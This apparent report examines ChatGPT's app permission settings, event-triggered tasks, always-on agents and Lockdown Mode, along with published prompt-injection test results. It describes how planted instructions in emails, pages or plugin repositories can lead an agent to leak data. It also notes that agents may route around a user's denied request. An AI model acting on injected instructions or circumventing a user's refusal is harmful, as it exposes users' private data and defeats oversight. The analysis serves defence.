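Approvals are harder to judge during longer tasks. A user who asks ChatGPT to move a meeting can compare each approval card with the request. But when the task is to prepare a product launch, Work may ask the user to approve an upload or a calendar change an hour later, after it has read dozens of files. The user then has less idea why Work chose that action, even if it is sensible.

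On web and mobile, Work went first to Pro, Enterprise and Edu users, then to Plus and Business. For Enterprise and Edu, it was off during a two-week preview, then turned on automatically unless an administrator had opted out. Administrators could still control which apps Work could use.

On the same day, OpenAI replaced the app directory with the Plugin Directory. A 2026 plugin packages apps, skills or both for a particular kind of work. A sales plugin, for example, might combine instructions for preparing a client meeting with apps that hold customer records and email. Some plugins contain only skills and do not connect to anything.

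Installing a plugin doesn't authorise its apps. The user still has to sign in to each service that requires an account, and a company's restrictions still apply. But a plugin can make it easier to combine tools in a risky way, because one package may include both a tool that reads outsiders' messages and another that sends replies.

Whoever writes a plugin's skills can influence how the model uses its tools. Since 28 August, Enterprise administrators have been able to import collections of plugins from GitHub and have ChatGPT update them daily. Settings in the repository can't override the administrator's, and the apps keep their usual permissions. But someone who gained control of the repository might still be able to change the instructions that employees' ChatGPT follows without adding a tool.

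### Tasks that start when a message arrives

In every connector attack the researchers demonstrated in 2025, the victim had to do something first, such as upload a file or ask about their email. On 25 August 2026, OpenAI released tasks that can run without a new request from the user.

To set up such a task in Work, a user describes what should start it and what ChatGPT should do. The first supported events were a new Gmail message, a new message in a Slack channel, and activity on a GitHub pull request (a proposed code change). When the event occurs, the other service notifies ChatGPT through a webhook, an automatic message between systems. ChatGPT then carries out the saved instructions using the connected account.

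Suppose the user from the supplier example creates this task on Monday: "When Anna emails about our meeting, check my calendar and prepare a reply." Her message arrives at 3 a.m. on Wednesday. ChatGPT reads it, looks for free times, and writes a reply while the user is asleep.

The user asked for this work before Anna's message existed. Someone who asks ChatGPT to summarise an email chooses when ChatGPT reads it, and may already have seen the message and noticed something wrong with it. With an event-triggered task, the sender chooses both the timing and the text, so an attacker no longer has to wait for the victim to ask a suitable question.

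Users can narrow a Gmail task by sender or subject. Filtering by sender protects better, since anyone can write a matching subject line. But it wouldn't help if an attacker had taken over the chosen sender's account, or if that sender forwarded a message containing hidden instructions. In Slack, the user must add ChatGPT to each channel it monitors, but any message there may then start a run. On GitHub, strangers can often open pull requests on public projects.

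If the task reaches an action that needs approval, it pauses until the user reviews the action. In the example, ChatGPT could finish the reply at 3 a.m. and leave it unsent until the user wakes up. The pause is a strong safeguard against sending a message that can't be taken back, but it doesn't undo anything ChatGPT has already read or done without asking. The user's permission settings determine how much ChatGPT may do without asking.

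The user also sees the approval request without having followed the conversation that led to it. To judge the request properly, they would have to open Anna's email and compare it with the reply. People who set up a task to save time may not want to do that for every message, and may be tempted to let more actions run unattended. These are inferences from how the tasks work, not findings from a reported attack.

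Plus and Pro users could create these tasks from the start, while Free and Go users couldn't. Administrators of Enterprise and Edu workspaces had to turn on a permission that was off by default. OpenAI tells ChatGPT for Healthcare customers not to use the tasks with patients' protected health information.

Users can share a task with someone else, who reviews the instructions, connects their own accounts and schedules an independent copy. This keeps the first user's mailbox private, but the copy may run another person's instructions with access to the recipient's mail.

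On 29 September OpenAI extended the idea to any supported plugin that can report events through MCP. The same day, it gave Enterprise customers team tasks, which several colleagues can maintain. A team task can, for example, post a weekly update to a Slack channel. It may use a shared connection, in which case its access depends on the connected account rather than on each colleague's own. Someone who can edit the task's instructions might therefore be able to make it use information they couldn't open themselves.

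### Dots

Also on 29 September, OpenAI introduced dots, which it describes as always-on agents that make progress on a user's goals between conversations. Each dot has its own cloud computer. The user gives it a goal, connects the apps it needs, and sets what it may do on its own.

An event-triggered task starts when something specific happens, such as an email arriving from Anna. A dot can take on something broader, such as keeping a project on schedule, and return to it repeatedly. A user setting up a dot therefore has to anticipate which actions will be acceptable in future situations. A permission that seems harmless, such as "You may reschedule internal meetings", could lead the dot to move a job interview.

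In its announcement, OpenAI says that dots can bring results back for review, but doesn't explain which actions always need approval. Dots run on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched with extra monitoring for cases where an agent has misunderstood its instructions. The monitoring can pause or stop a conversation so that the user can decide what to do. This may help, but OpenAI gives no figures on how often the monitoring catches a misunderstanding.

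OpenAI first released dots to Pro and Business Premium users aged 18 or over, except Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Enterprise customers received dots as a beta that was off by default. For the first month, eligible users could run dots without using their plan allowances.

A month later, OpenAI let some Pro users in the US text their dot through iMessage or RCS. The dot uses the same memory and plugins as it does in the ChatGPT app. OpenAI says that only the user can text the dot, that the dot can't text anyone else, and that this feature gives it no access to the user's other text conversations. Linq, an outside messaging company, sends and receives the texts. OpenAI reports extensive penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system, but its announcement doesn't include the results.

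### Share trades and other financial actions

By November 2026, users could also trade assets such as shares within ChatGPT through certain plugins. OpenAI's own Finances feature, launched in May, let users review their spending and investments but could not move money, pay bills or place trades.

OpenAI requires separate, explicit confirmation for each transaction. Connecting a brokerage account doesn't authorise a trade, and neither does a saved permission that lets the app take other actions without asking. The user reviews the proposed trade in a confirmation step that the financial provider controls, and the provider then carries out the trade.

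This is similar to Zapier's 2023 fix, which moved the final confirmation to Zapier's own site. It is stronger than an ordinary approval setting in one respect, since the trade doesn't go ahead just because ChatGPT misjudged its risk or an app mislabelled a tool. The provider can show the amount and the share it received in the request.

The user can't tell from the confirmation whether the trade is a good idea. If ChatGPT recommended the shares because of a false claim planted on a web page, the confirmation would be accurate, but the purchase would still be a bad one. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT can make mistakes and is not a licensed adviser or broker.

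OpenAI intends these actions for adults with a US-registered ChatGPT account and an eligible account with the provider. Its page gives asset trades as an example but does not list every kind of payment the rule covers, so it is unclear whether a refund through a custom Stripe server would need the same provider-controlled confirmation. It is safer for a company to assume that it would not, and to set its own limit on refunds.

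### Adding a custom server in late 2026

Custom servers remain useful when the directory has no suitable app. Users no longer have to find and turn on developer mode to add one. OpenAI's help article, last updated around 27 October 2026, describes this process:

1. Open Plugins, select the plus button, and choose "Add custom MCP server".
2. Enter a name and the server's public address, or choose a Secure MCP Tunnel.
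3. Set up authentication.
4. Read the risk warning and tick "I understand and want to continue".
5. Select "Create as a plugin", then check the tools that ChatGPT has found.
6. Install the plugin and select it in a new conversation.

The tunnel lets ChatGPT reach a server on a private network or on a developer's own computer without exposing the server to the public internet. Early users of developer mode had to find their own way to do this.

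OpenAI shows users the risk warning for every server, when they are deciding whether to trust its operator. In the original developer mode, they had to turn on a hard-to-find setting once before adding any servers. The new warning is better timed, but the new process also makes custom servers easier to find for people who wouldn't have looked for a developer setting. In 2025, Willison doubted that warnings would make users understand prompt injection, and showing them a checkbox more often doesn't resolve that doubt.

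The warning also appears before the user sees the server's tools. Someone could accept it believing the server is a search service, then discover a tool that deletes records. The final check of the tool list is therefore worth doing, especially since users can combine custom servers with plugins from the directory in one conversation.

### Conflicting statements about personal plans

OpenAI's documents are unclear on whether individual subscribers can still use write tools on custom servers. When OpenAI launched developer mode on 10 September 2025, it announced that Plus and Pro users could use all of a server's tools. But a version of its help article from about December 2025 limited Pro users to reading.

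The edition from around 27 October 2026 keeps that limit. It says that full MCP support is available only to Business, Enterprise and Edu customers, and that Pro users can connect custom servers with "read/fetch permissions". Its answer about personal plans doesn't mention Plus.

One explanation is that the help article is out of date. Its question about Pro users still refers to the "full MCP beta", although OpenAI removed the beta label from app creation in May 2026. The article already contained the restriction in late 2025, shortly after OpenAI launched write tools for the same subscribers. But OpenAI could still have withdrawn those tools from personal accounts later.

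Until OpenAI reconciles its statements, a Plus or Pro subscriber who adds a server would be wise to assume the server can write, and to give it an account with permissions too limited for it to do serious damage.

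## How approval of write actions changed

When OpenAI first let users connect servers with write tools, ChatGPT required confirmation before every write by default. It now estimates how risky each action is and, by default, requires confirmation only for the riskier ones. The tools and account access are the same under both rules, but some writes can now go ahead before anyone has looked at them.

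### From any change to important changes

On 8 June 2026, OpenAI replaced the Action consent control with App permissions, according to its release notes, *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu* (2026). Administrators could set the new control to "Always ask", "Any changes" or "Important actions", either for the whole workspace or for a single app. On the same day, OpenAI began letting users send drafted emails from a conversation.

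Under the default setting, "Important actions", ChatGPT read from apps without asking, but asked before taking actions that might have a significant effect outside ChatGPT, expose sensitive information or be hard to reverse.

Personal accounts got similar choices that month, with one preference for all apps and separate ones for individual apps, according to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog* (2026). By July there was a fourth option, "Never ask". OpenAI's *Kawalan pentadbir, keselamatan dan pematuhan untuk pemalam dan aplikasi*, the Malay edition of a help page for administrators, lists this option and says some administrators would find it only in an individual app's settings.

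OpenAI's June 2026 whitepaper contradicts itself on when ChatGPT asks before a write. OpenAI first states that for external writes "ChatGPT requires user confirmation before execution". Two pages later, it says administrators can have ChatGPT ask only before important or potentially sensitive actions, or give it even more freedom. The later passage matches the release notes.

### The four current settings

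By September 2026 OpenAI had changed the options' names from ones that mostly described when ChatGPT would ask for approval to ones that mostly describe what it may do without asking. OpenAI's help pages give no official conversion, so the table matches old and new names by their descriptions.

| Current setting | Earlier label | What ChatGPT may do without asking | Where OpenAI offers it |
|---|---|---|---|
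| Always ask | Always ask | Nothing | Account-wide, workspace-wide, and for individual apps |
| Allow read actions | Any changes | Read | The same places |
| Allow low-risk actions | Important actions | Read, and make changes that it rates as low-risk | The same places |
| Allow all actions | Never ask | Any action the app supports | Some individual apps and connected accounts |

The rule in the third row may have changed slightly. Some actions, such as renaming a shared folder, are neither important nor clearly low-risk. If the setting names are accurate, ChatGPT would have taken these actions without asking under the old setting and would ask first under the new one. But OpenAI may have changed only the name and kept sorting actions as before.

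Not every app offers every setting. Where the controls exist, a user can set connected accounts differently, for example "Always ask" for a work mailbox and "Allow low-risk actions" for a personal one. A narrower setting or workspace policy can override the broad default. The standard account-wide and workspace-wide menus leave out "Allow all actions", so users can't turn off prompts for every app with a single setting. OpenAI notes that some workspaces have older policies that differ.

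Users can also change the rule from an approval card, perhaps without meaning to. Some cards have an "Allow low-risk actions" button, which approves the current action and lets ChatGPT take later low-risk actions through the same account. Someone who had chosen "Always ask" might press it to send one email, and would then see fewer prompts for later edits.

The "Always allow" button lets supported actions run without repeated prompts. OpenAI offers it for some personal accounts that the user has explicitly connected, but not as a lasting permission for members of managed workspaces or for actions that need an additional safety review.

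### The default and the 70% figure

The general plugin setting for personal users is "Allow low-risk actions" by default. OpenAI stated this on 14 September 2026, when it announced that new connections to its Health plugin, which connects a user's health information to ChatGPT, would follow the user's general plugin setting.

ChatGPT can then use the connected health data whenever it seems relevant without asking each time, except for sensitive actions. OpenAI's example is a user asking ChatGPT to email a running partner a training plan based on the data.

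OpenAI explained the change by reporting that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen to let ChatGPT use their connected health data without asking each time.

This is a reasonable argument about convenience. If most people who connect their health data later turn off the prompts for using it, leaving the prompts off by default saves them a step. They have also already decided to connect the data, so asking again before each use may add little.

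But the figure is much weaker evidence about write access, because it concerns using health data in ChatGPT. Users who are happy for ChatGPT to look up their sleep records have not necessarily agreed to unsupervised edits in Google Drive. The figure also excludes people who were too worried about privacy to connect Health. Up to 30% of the people it covers had not made this choice, and new users who share their preference will have to find the setting and change it.

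The figure also doesn't show that the 70% had weighed the risk. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Somebody who has dismissed the same health prompt 20 times might switch it off for any of these reasons. Figures on how often use without asking had gone wrong would be more relevant to whether the default is safe, but OpenAI gave none.

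### One task under each setting

The settings differ most when ChatGPT makes many calls for a single request. Suppose a client has moved a deadline, and the user asks ChatGPT to update the project and confirm the new date. ChatGPT makes ten calls:

- **Six reads.** It searches the user's mail, opens two messages from the client, searches the calendar, and opens the project plan and the budget.
- **Three small edits.** It changes a date in the plan and a figure in the budget, and adds a note to a calendar event.
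- **One email.** It writes to the client to confirm the date.

The table covers a case in which every call that needs approval produces its own card, the user approves each one, and nobody presses a button that changes later prompts. In this case, ChatGPT also rates the reads as low-risk and the email as higher-risk. The rating of the edits is uncertain, so the table shows both possibilities.

| Setting | Reads | Edits | Email | Total prompts |
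|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Allow read actions | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Allow low-risk actions, if the edits are low-risk | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Allow low-risk actions, if the edits are higher-risk | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Allow all actions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI's published examples do not make clear which writes count as low-risk. Its list of actions that may need additional review includes "Creating, editing, or deleting a file or record", which covers nearly every write in an office. If ChatGPT asked for approval of all of them, "Allow low-risk actions" would work almost exactly like "Allow read actions". Since OpenAI offers both settings, ChatGPT presumably makes some edits without asking.

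It is also unclear how closely ChatGPT checks each edit. Correcting a typo and replacing a contract's payment terms may be the same tool call with different text. A classifier could distinguish them only by checking that text, and even then it might not detect whether the document was a draft or the signed version.

Users who want to be asked about every edit should therefore choose "Allow read actions". In this example, they would see at most three more prompts than with the default.

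### Whether people read the prompts

A permission prompt protects users only if they are prepared to refuse it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the largest test of this, in which users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concerned harmless commands, so the rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

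The company therefore hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

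Under "Always ask", five tasks like the client's deadline would produce 50 prompts. By then, if office users behaved like the testers, they would refuse a dangerous action about one time in 20. Office users may well refuse more often, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and an email to an unfamiliar address is easier to recognise as wrong than many shell commands. The early refusal rate is more worrying than the later one, because it was low before the testers had seen many prompts.

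Smaller studies found similar habits. Before testing a new consent system for MCP tools, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed its 16 participants on how they usually handled prompts. Three reported reading them carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make them go away. The sample was small and recruited through university departments and LinkedIn, so the exact shares mean little.

Fatigue can lead users to turn prompts off altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems that AI agents caused with files, and counts weaknesses in user review as a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 80 of the 105, the agent's actions were approved automatically, which the researchers connect to the fact that a session can produce hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, for example by showing a command that ran a script but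 not what the script would do. Some reports fell into both groups. All the reports describe problems, so they can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval causes damage.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites ChatGPT Actions as an example of approval prompts with so little context that users are essentially guessing. "ChatGPT Actions" probably refers to the actions in custom GPTs. The approval cards for apps now describe the proposed action, which is an improvement, but a user still has to know what an edit to a file such as "Budget v3" would affect.

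### Fewer prompts and more reliance on the classifier

If people approve most prompts without much thought, OpenAI has a good case for asking less often. But software now has to decide which actions to ask about, and when it wrongly rates a harmful action as low-risk, even a careful user doesn't get a chance to refuse it.

In the same experiment, Anthropic also tested its auto mode, in which a classifier, rather than a person, checks each tool call. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six of the 116 it let through, and neither stopped the other 110. The classifier did equally well in short and long sessions.

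Anthropic produced these results for its own product and published them to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Willison accepted that the mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the company's claims about prompt injection. In October, Anthropic announced that it would make auto mode the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, so OpenAI isn't the only company moving away from routine approval.

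However, the two companies use their classifiers differently. When Anthropic's auto mode detects a dangerous action, it blocks the action, and the agent usually tries another approach or asks the user. Under "Allow low-risk actions", ChatGPT may deny a risky action or show a card that lets the user approve it.

As a rough calculation, suppose ChatGPT's classifier flagged 89% of dangerous actions and always showed a card for them, and users refused 17% of those cards, the testers' rate early in a session. About 15 of every 100 dangerous actions would be stopped. If ChatGPT showed a card for every action, users refusing at the testers' rates would stop 17 of every 100 dangerous actions early in a session and five later. Showing fewer cards would help keep users' refusal rate from falling, but most dangerous actions would still go ahead. On these assumptions, users would be much better protected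 if ChatGPT denied dangerous actions outright, but OpenAI's help pages don't list which ones it denies.

OpenAI's documents on its app permissions don't include a comparable test of the classifier behind them. The closest measurement is of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Anthropic, a competitor, commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each, against both companies' agents. The attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when OpenAI's model ran in Codex with full access, and 5.83% with Codex's automatic review on. None succeeded against the Claude models running in auto mode.

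Automatic review prevented more than two thirds of the successful attacks on Codex, which suggests that OpenAI can build a useful automatic review. The result doesn't directly apply to an email or calendar app. The testers also used their own browser connection, which lacked the safeguards in OpenAI's. OpenAI released a new version of the review shortly before Anthropic published the result.

### Prompts that would be easier to judge

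Several researchers have looked for alternatives to either prompting users too often or trusting software too much. Michael and Roesner's *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examines 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. As *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) summarises their findings, users often have to choose between approving actions repeatedly and relying on an automated review they can't inspect. A permission set in advance may also be wrong for a later situation.

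An alternative is to limit what "always" covers. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system that limited each lasting approval to a boundary, such as a particular resource, whereas the ordinary prompts approved a whole tool. With the new system, participants chose lasting approvals 3.5 times as often, and approvals they had already given covered 41.9% of tool calls. For the client's deadline, such a rule might be "You may edit files in this project's folder". ChatGPT's low-risk setting instead approves actions based on their estimated risk, which is less work for users but harder for them to predict.

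ChatGPT could also ask the user to approve the whole task at once. In Claude Code, users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. This shows that people are willing to read and refuse some kinds of request, though it doesn't prove that they would notice an attack, since they may reject plans because they want the work done differently. A single card listing the three edits and the email would also let the user check that the project plan and the email gave the same date.

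Reviewing the whole task can reveal problems that no single approval card shows. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that an action can be acceptable by itself and still complete something the user has forbidden. For example, a user might tell ChatGPT not to give the client the internal budget. ChatGPT could copy the figures into the project plan and then share the plan with the client. Both actions are ordinary, but together they give the client the budget. The researchers built a review screen that restated the user's intention and showed the combined effect of the actions. People using it made fewer unsafe approvals than people given a log with the same evidence, though the study was too small to be sure of the difference.

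According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents look for another way to finish a task after the user denies a request. A user who refuses to let ChatGPT email a budget to a client may not want the client to see it at all, but ChatGPT might take the refusal to apply only to the email and share the file instead. The card's "Deny" button covers only the action on the card, so the user would do better to explain the refusal in the conversation.

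### Elevated Risk labels

On 13 February 2026, OpenAI also announced a standard "Elevated Risk" label to warn users before they turn on certain features in ChatGPT, Codex and its Atlas browser. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that some features that use a network carry risks that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address. OpenAI wants users to decide whether to accept those risks.

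OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" label is a shield with an exclamation mark, usually beside an explanation or a link to one. The most common risk behind it is prompt injection, according to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*. Developer mode has the label, and OpenAI's help pages warn that "Allow all actions" also carries elevated risk.

OpenAI offers features with this label as optional early access, outside the standard representations and warranties it makes for its generally available services. A company that turns one on therefore accepts more of the risk, and its lawyers may want to know that before an administrator enables the feature.

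A label doesn't restrict what ChatGPT can do. OpenAI plans to remove the label from a feature once safeguards have reduced the risk enough for general use. It hasn't published a threshold for this, such as a maximum success rate for attacks, so users will have to trust OpenAI's judgment that the feature has become safer.

### What Lockdown Mode blocks

Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI announced on the same day, is an optional setting that restricts ChatGPT by limiting or turning off features an attacker could use to get private data out. OpenAI calls the restrictions deterministic, meaning that they follow fixed rules and don't depend on the model recognising an attack. This avoids the weakness of a risk classifier but also blocks many harmless requests.

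OpenAI first offered the mode to Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers customers. It intended the mode for a small group of people with high security needs, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. On 4 June 2026 it began extending the mode to personal accounts and to Business accounts that customers set up themselves.

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page lists the main restrictions:

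- ChatGPT can browse only cached copies of web pages.
- It may not display images in ordinary answers or retrieve them from the web.
- Deep research and agent mode, in which ChatGPT operates a browser, are off.
- Code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editing workspace, cannot connect to the network.
- ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis, though users can still upload their own.

Several of these measures close routes that researchers had used to send data out. Zenity's attack on the Google Drive connector sent it through an image, and ShadowLeak sent it when deep research opened a web page. The mode doesn't stop malicious instructions in an uploaded file or a cached page from reaching the model, so they may still cause ChatGPT to give a wrong answer.

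On personal and self-managed Business accounts, Lockdown Mode also blocks app writes and live access to outside services where these conflict with its protections. OpenAI doesn't list which writes conflict. In its June announcement, OpenAI listed "live connectors" among the features the mode limits or turns off, so users will probably lose much of what apps do. Finances and the shopping agents don't work at all in this mode.

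The user can turn the mode off for a single chat, which makes it easier to use but also creates a weak point. Someone who needs to answer a supplier's email may turn off the protection in the same chat where ChatGPT will read the supplier's message.

### Why writes rank above reads

In managed workspaces, such as those on the Enterprise plan, administrators decide which apps people in Lockdown Mode may use. OpenAI gives them a ranking of the risk that an action will leak data:

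| App and action | OpenAI's rating |
|---|---|
| Any read or write through an untrusted app | High |
| A write through a trusted app, where outsiders might see the result | High |
| A write through a trusted app, where only trusted people can see the result | Medium, but riskier than a read |
| A read through a trusted app | Medium |
| A search of an index that administrators manage | Medium |

An attacker may be able to see the result of a write. Only the user can read a private reminder that ChatGPT adds to their calendar, but if ChatGPT creates an event with a customer list in the description and invites an outsider, the outsider gets the list. Both are calendar writes through a trusted app, so an administrator has to consider who will see the result as well as which app ChatGPT uses.

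A read through a trusted app doesn't normally reveal anything to an attacker. When ChatGPT searches Google Drive, for example, the query goes to Google. But the search may return confidential files, which a later write could leak. With an untrusted app, even the query can leak data.

This ranking uses a different test from the low-risk setting. Lockdown Mode's test is who can see the result, while the permission settings also take into account whether an action affects another service and whether the user can undo it. Changing one date in a project plan is a small edit that is easy to reverse, but if the client can open the plan, a misled model could just as easily put private information there. The permission settings treat exposing sensitive information as a reason for review, but ChatGPT would have to identify both what it was writing and who could read the file.

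### Why apps stay on when agent mode goes off

Lockdown Mode always turns off agent mode, but it doesn't automatically turn off apps in managed workspaces. OpenAI says some critical work depends on apps, so it keeps them available and lets administrators choose exactly which apps and actions to allow. Its general reason for disabling some features entirely is that it can't always provide strong deterministic guarantees about data safety.

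Apps are also easier to restrict in this way. An administrator can go through an app's list of actions and, for example, leave calendar search on but turn invitations off. For Gmail, they could allow ChatGPT to send only to the company's own domain. A browser agent has no comparable list, because nearly every page it visits may contain a form or link that could send data out. OpenAI doesn't make this comparison explicitly, but it would explain why the same mode treats apps and browser agents differently.

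Lockdown Mode leaves many decisions to the administrator. To use it in a managed workspace, the administrator creates a role, marks it as a Lockdown Mode role and assigns people to it. The role's restrictions apply even if another role would allow a feature. But if the finance team's Lockdown Mode role includes an app that can send email to anyone, the mode doesn't by itself remove that ability. OpenAI acknowledges that data can still leak through enabled apps.

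An administrator who followed the ranking would still need other protection against damage. The ranking would place deleting a customer record at medium risk if only colleagues could see the result, because nothing would leak. But the company would lose the record, so it would need an approval prompt, a disabled delete action or a backup to guard against that.

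## What OpenAI tested and published for apps and for browser agents

When OpenAI launched its first browser agents, it published system cards describing the risks it had identified, the tests it had run and the safeguards it had added. The cards report how often attacks succeeded and how often the agents asked for approval. OpenAI's June 2026 whitepaper on app security describes safeguards but gives no test scores. Most of the scores relevant to apps come from system cards for the models that use those apps.

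This difference shrank in September 2026, when OpenAI launched dots and published the results of testing them with thousands of malicious emails.

### Operator's mistakes and safeguards

OpenAI released its browser agent Operator in January 2025. The Decoder reported that month, citing The Information, that worries about prompt injection had delayed the launch.

The *Operator System Card* (2025) explains how OpenAI decided which actions needed a human. The company rated actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them. Operator had to ask before sending an email or deleting a calendar event, and had to refuse to buy or sell shares. OpenAI later allowed share trades through some plugins.

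To measure mistakes, OpenAI ran Operator without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling everyday tasks such as shopping and managing email. It made 13 errors. The user could have reversed eight of them within minutes, but five were harder to undo or potentially severe:

- an email to the wrong person;
- two bulk removals of email labels;
- a medication reminder with the wrong date;
- a wrong item in a food order.

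ChatGPT could make most of these mistakes through an app too. The whitepaper names mistaken writes as a risk but gives no figure for how often they happen.

OpenAI trained Operator to ask before finalising such actions. On 607 test tasks, it asked in an average of 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. The two figures are close, so OpenAI may have counted every mistake Operator asked about as prevented. That would be optimistic, because Anthropic's testers later rarely refused dangerous commands.

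OpenAI tested the final model on 31 prompt injection scenarios that had fooled earlier versions. It was susceptible in 23% of cases, compared with 62% without safeguards and 47% with written instructions alone. OpenAI reviewed the remaining failures by hand and considered only one truly concerning.

A separate monitor watched the screen and paused Operator when it detected a possible attack. It caught 99% of 77 attacks from red-teaming sessions and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. If false alarms were spread evenly, that rate would interrupt about one in ten harmless 30-screen tasks. OpenAI had raised the share of attacks caught from 79% to 99% in one day, after testers found new attacks.

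The outside testers came from 20 countries. They often used mock websites and emails to avoid real harm, and OpenAI acknowledged that they might have missed the worst cases as a result. It gave this as a reason to release Operator to a small group first. On sensitive sites such as email, a "watch mode" paused Operator when the user stopped watching.

In May 2025, OpenAI replaced Operator's GPT-4o model with one based on o3 and published an addendum describing the same layers of protection (OpenAI, 2025).

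### ChatGPT agent and its connectors

ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, combined Operator's browser with deep research, a terminal for running code, and connectors. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) warns that prompt injection could have a greater impact than in earlier products because the agent has more tools available at once.

The table shows how often each model resisted the attacks, without the product's other safeguards.

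| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator with o3 | Operator with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore planted instructions, text browser | 99.5% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Ignore planted instructions, visual browser | 95% | 89% | 82% |
| Avoid leaking data already in the conversation, visual browser | 78% | 80% | 75% |
| Avoid fetching data and leaking it, visual browser | 67% | 75% | 58% |

ChatGPT agent was better at ignoring irrelevant instructions than either version of Operator, but Operator's o3 version was better at protecting data. The 99.5% score is not directly comparable with the others because it comes from synthetic examples, while the visual browser scenarios came from red-teaming.

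All four tests used a browser, so the results don't cover connectors. OpenAI names connectors in the card as a place from which an attacker might steal data. The agent failed the last test a third of the time with the browser alone, and that test is the most relevant to connectors because a connector gives the agent another way to fetch private data.

The card's account of prompt injection doesn't specify whether connectors were read-only. ChatGPT's connectors were still read-only that summer, so the agent would have needed its browser to send an email or change a document. OpenAI therefore had good reason to concentrate on the browser, but it should have scored connectors too. A month before OpenAI published the card, Radware had reported ShadowLeak, which stole data through a read-only Gmail connector.

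OpenAI also found that the agent asked for confirmation before 91% of the actions that needed it, a figure OpenAI considers an underestimate. The agent did better on critical actions. It asked every time before completing a financial transaction or changing a document's permissions, and 99.9% of the time before sending high-stakes messages. However, it refused only 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, compared with 98% for the o3 version of Operator.

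Several cybersecurity organisations tested the agent for prompt injection. At launch, OpenAI turned off ChatGPT's memory in the agent, restricted the terminal's network access and kept watch mode. Its chief executive warned publicly that the agent could disclose data. *OpenAI CEO Warns of ChatGPT Agent Data Disclosure Risks* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classes those warnings as a hazard because nobody had reported harm.

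### Descriptions of app safeguards

Developer mode followed in September 2025. OpenAI published its fullest explanation of its app safeguards nine months later in the whitepaper, which covers its own apps, custom servers and plugins. The whitepaper describes in detail how ChatGPT stores tokens, checks permissions and logs tool calls.

OpenAI also claims in the whitepaper that its training has "measurably increased resistance" to prompt injection, but doesn't give the measurement. It mentions Zenity's AgentFlayer attack and says monitors and other tools can mitigate prompts like the ones Zenity used. It doesn't report how often these defenses succeed.

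In its help article on custom servers, OpenAI says about app safety that it "performs red-teaming, monitoring, and warnings for write actions". This suggests that OpenAI tests these actions, but the statement doesn't identify the testers, the apps they attacked or the results, so a customer can't use it to judge the risk. App review doesn't fill this gap, because it mainly checks individual apps.

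In its October 2026 release note on the iCloud plugins, OpenAI gives no test results either.

OpenAI has published more about one attack on connected email. Its post about designing agents to resist prompt injection includes the text of a 2025 attack whose details match ShadowLeak, along with the attack's success rate in testing.

Some of the difference has an innocent explanation. OpenAI often publishes system cards for new models, and Operator and ChatGPT agent both ran on models it had trained to act. Apps give existing models new tools, so OpenAI can add a way to send email without releasing a new model. But if ChatGPT sends a private file to a stranger, the consequences for the user are much the same whether it used a new model or a new tool.

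### Connector scores in the model cards

The strongest evidence that OpenAI tested apps is in its cards for general models. Several of these include tests of prompt injection through connectors and function calls (also known as tool calls).

NeuralTrust, an AI security company, reports the scores for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in three versions in 2026. Higher scores are better, and 1 is perfect.

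| Version of GPT-5.6 | Connectors | Search and function calls |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |
| Terra | 1.000 | 0.946 |
| Luna | 0.999 | 0.897 |

GPT-5.6's connector scores are excellent, but NeuralTrust notes that the test used known attacks. The scores therefore show that the model resists attacks OpenAI had already collected, and are weaker evidence that it would resist new ones, such as the method Radware used to get around OpenAI's fix for ShadowLeak.

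Sol's result in the other column is less reassuring. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, Sol failed to resist 9% of them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar pattern in results that OpenAI added to the card in August. Attacks that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often than those typed directly into the chat, which rarely worked.

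OpenAI dropped both tests from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), explaining that recent models had "saturated" them, meaning that models score so well that the tests no longer help to tell them apart. The connector scores fit that explanation, but 0.910 still leaves room for improvement. OpenAI may have been referring to later models.

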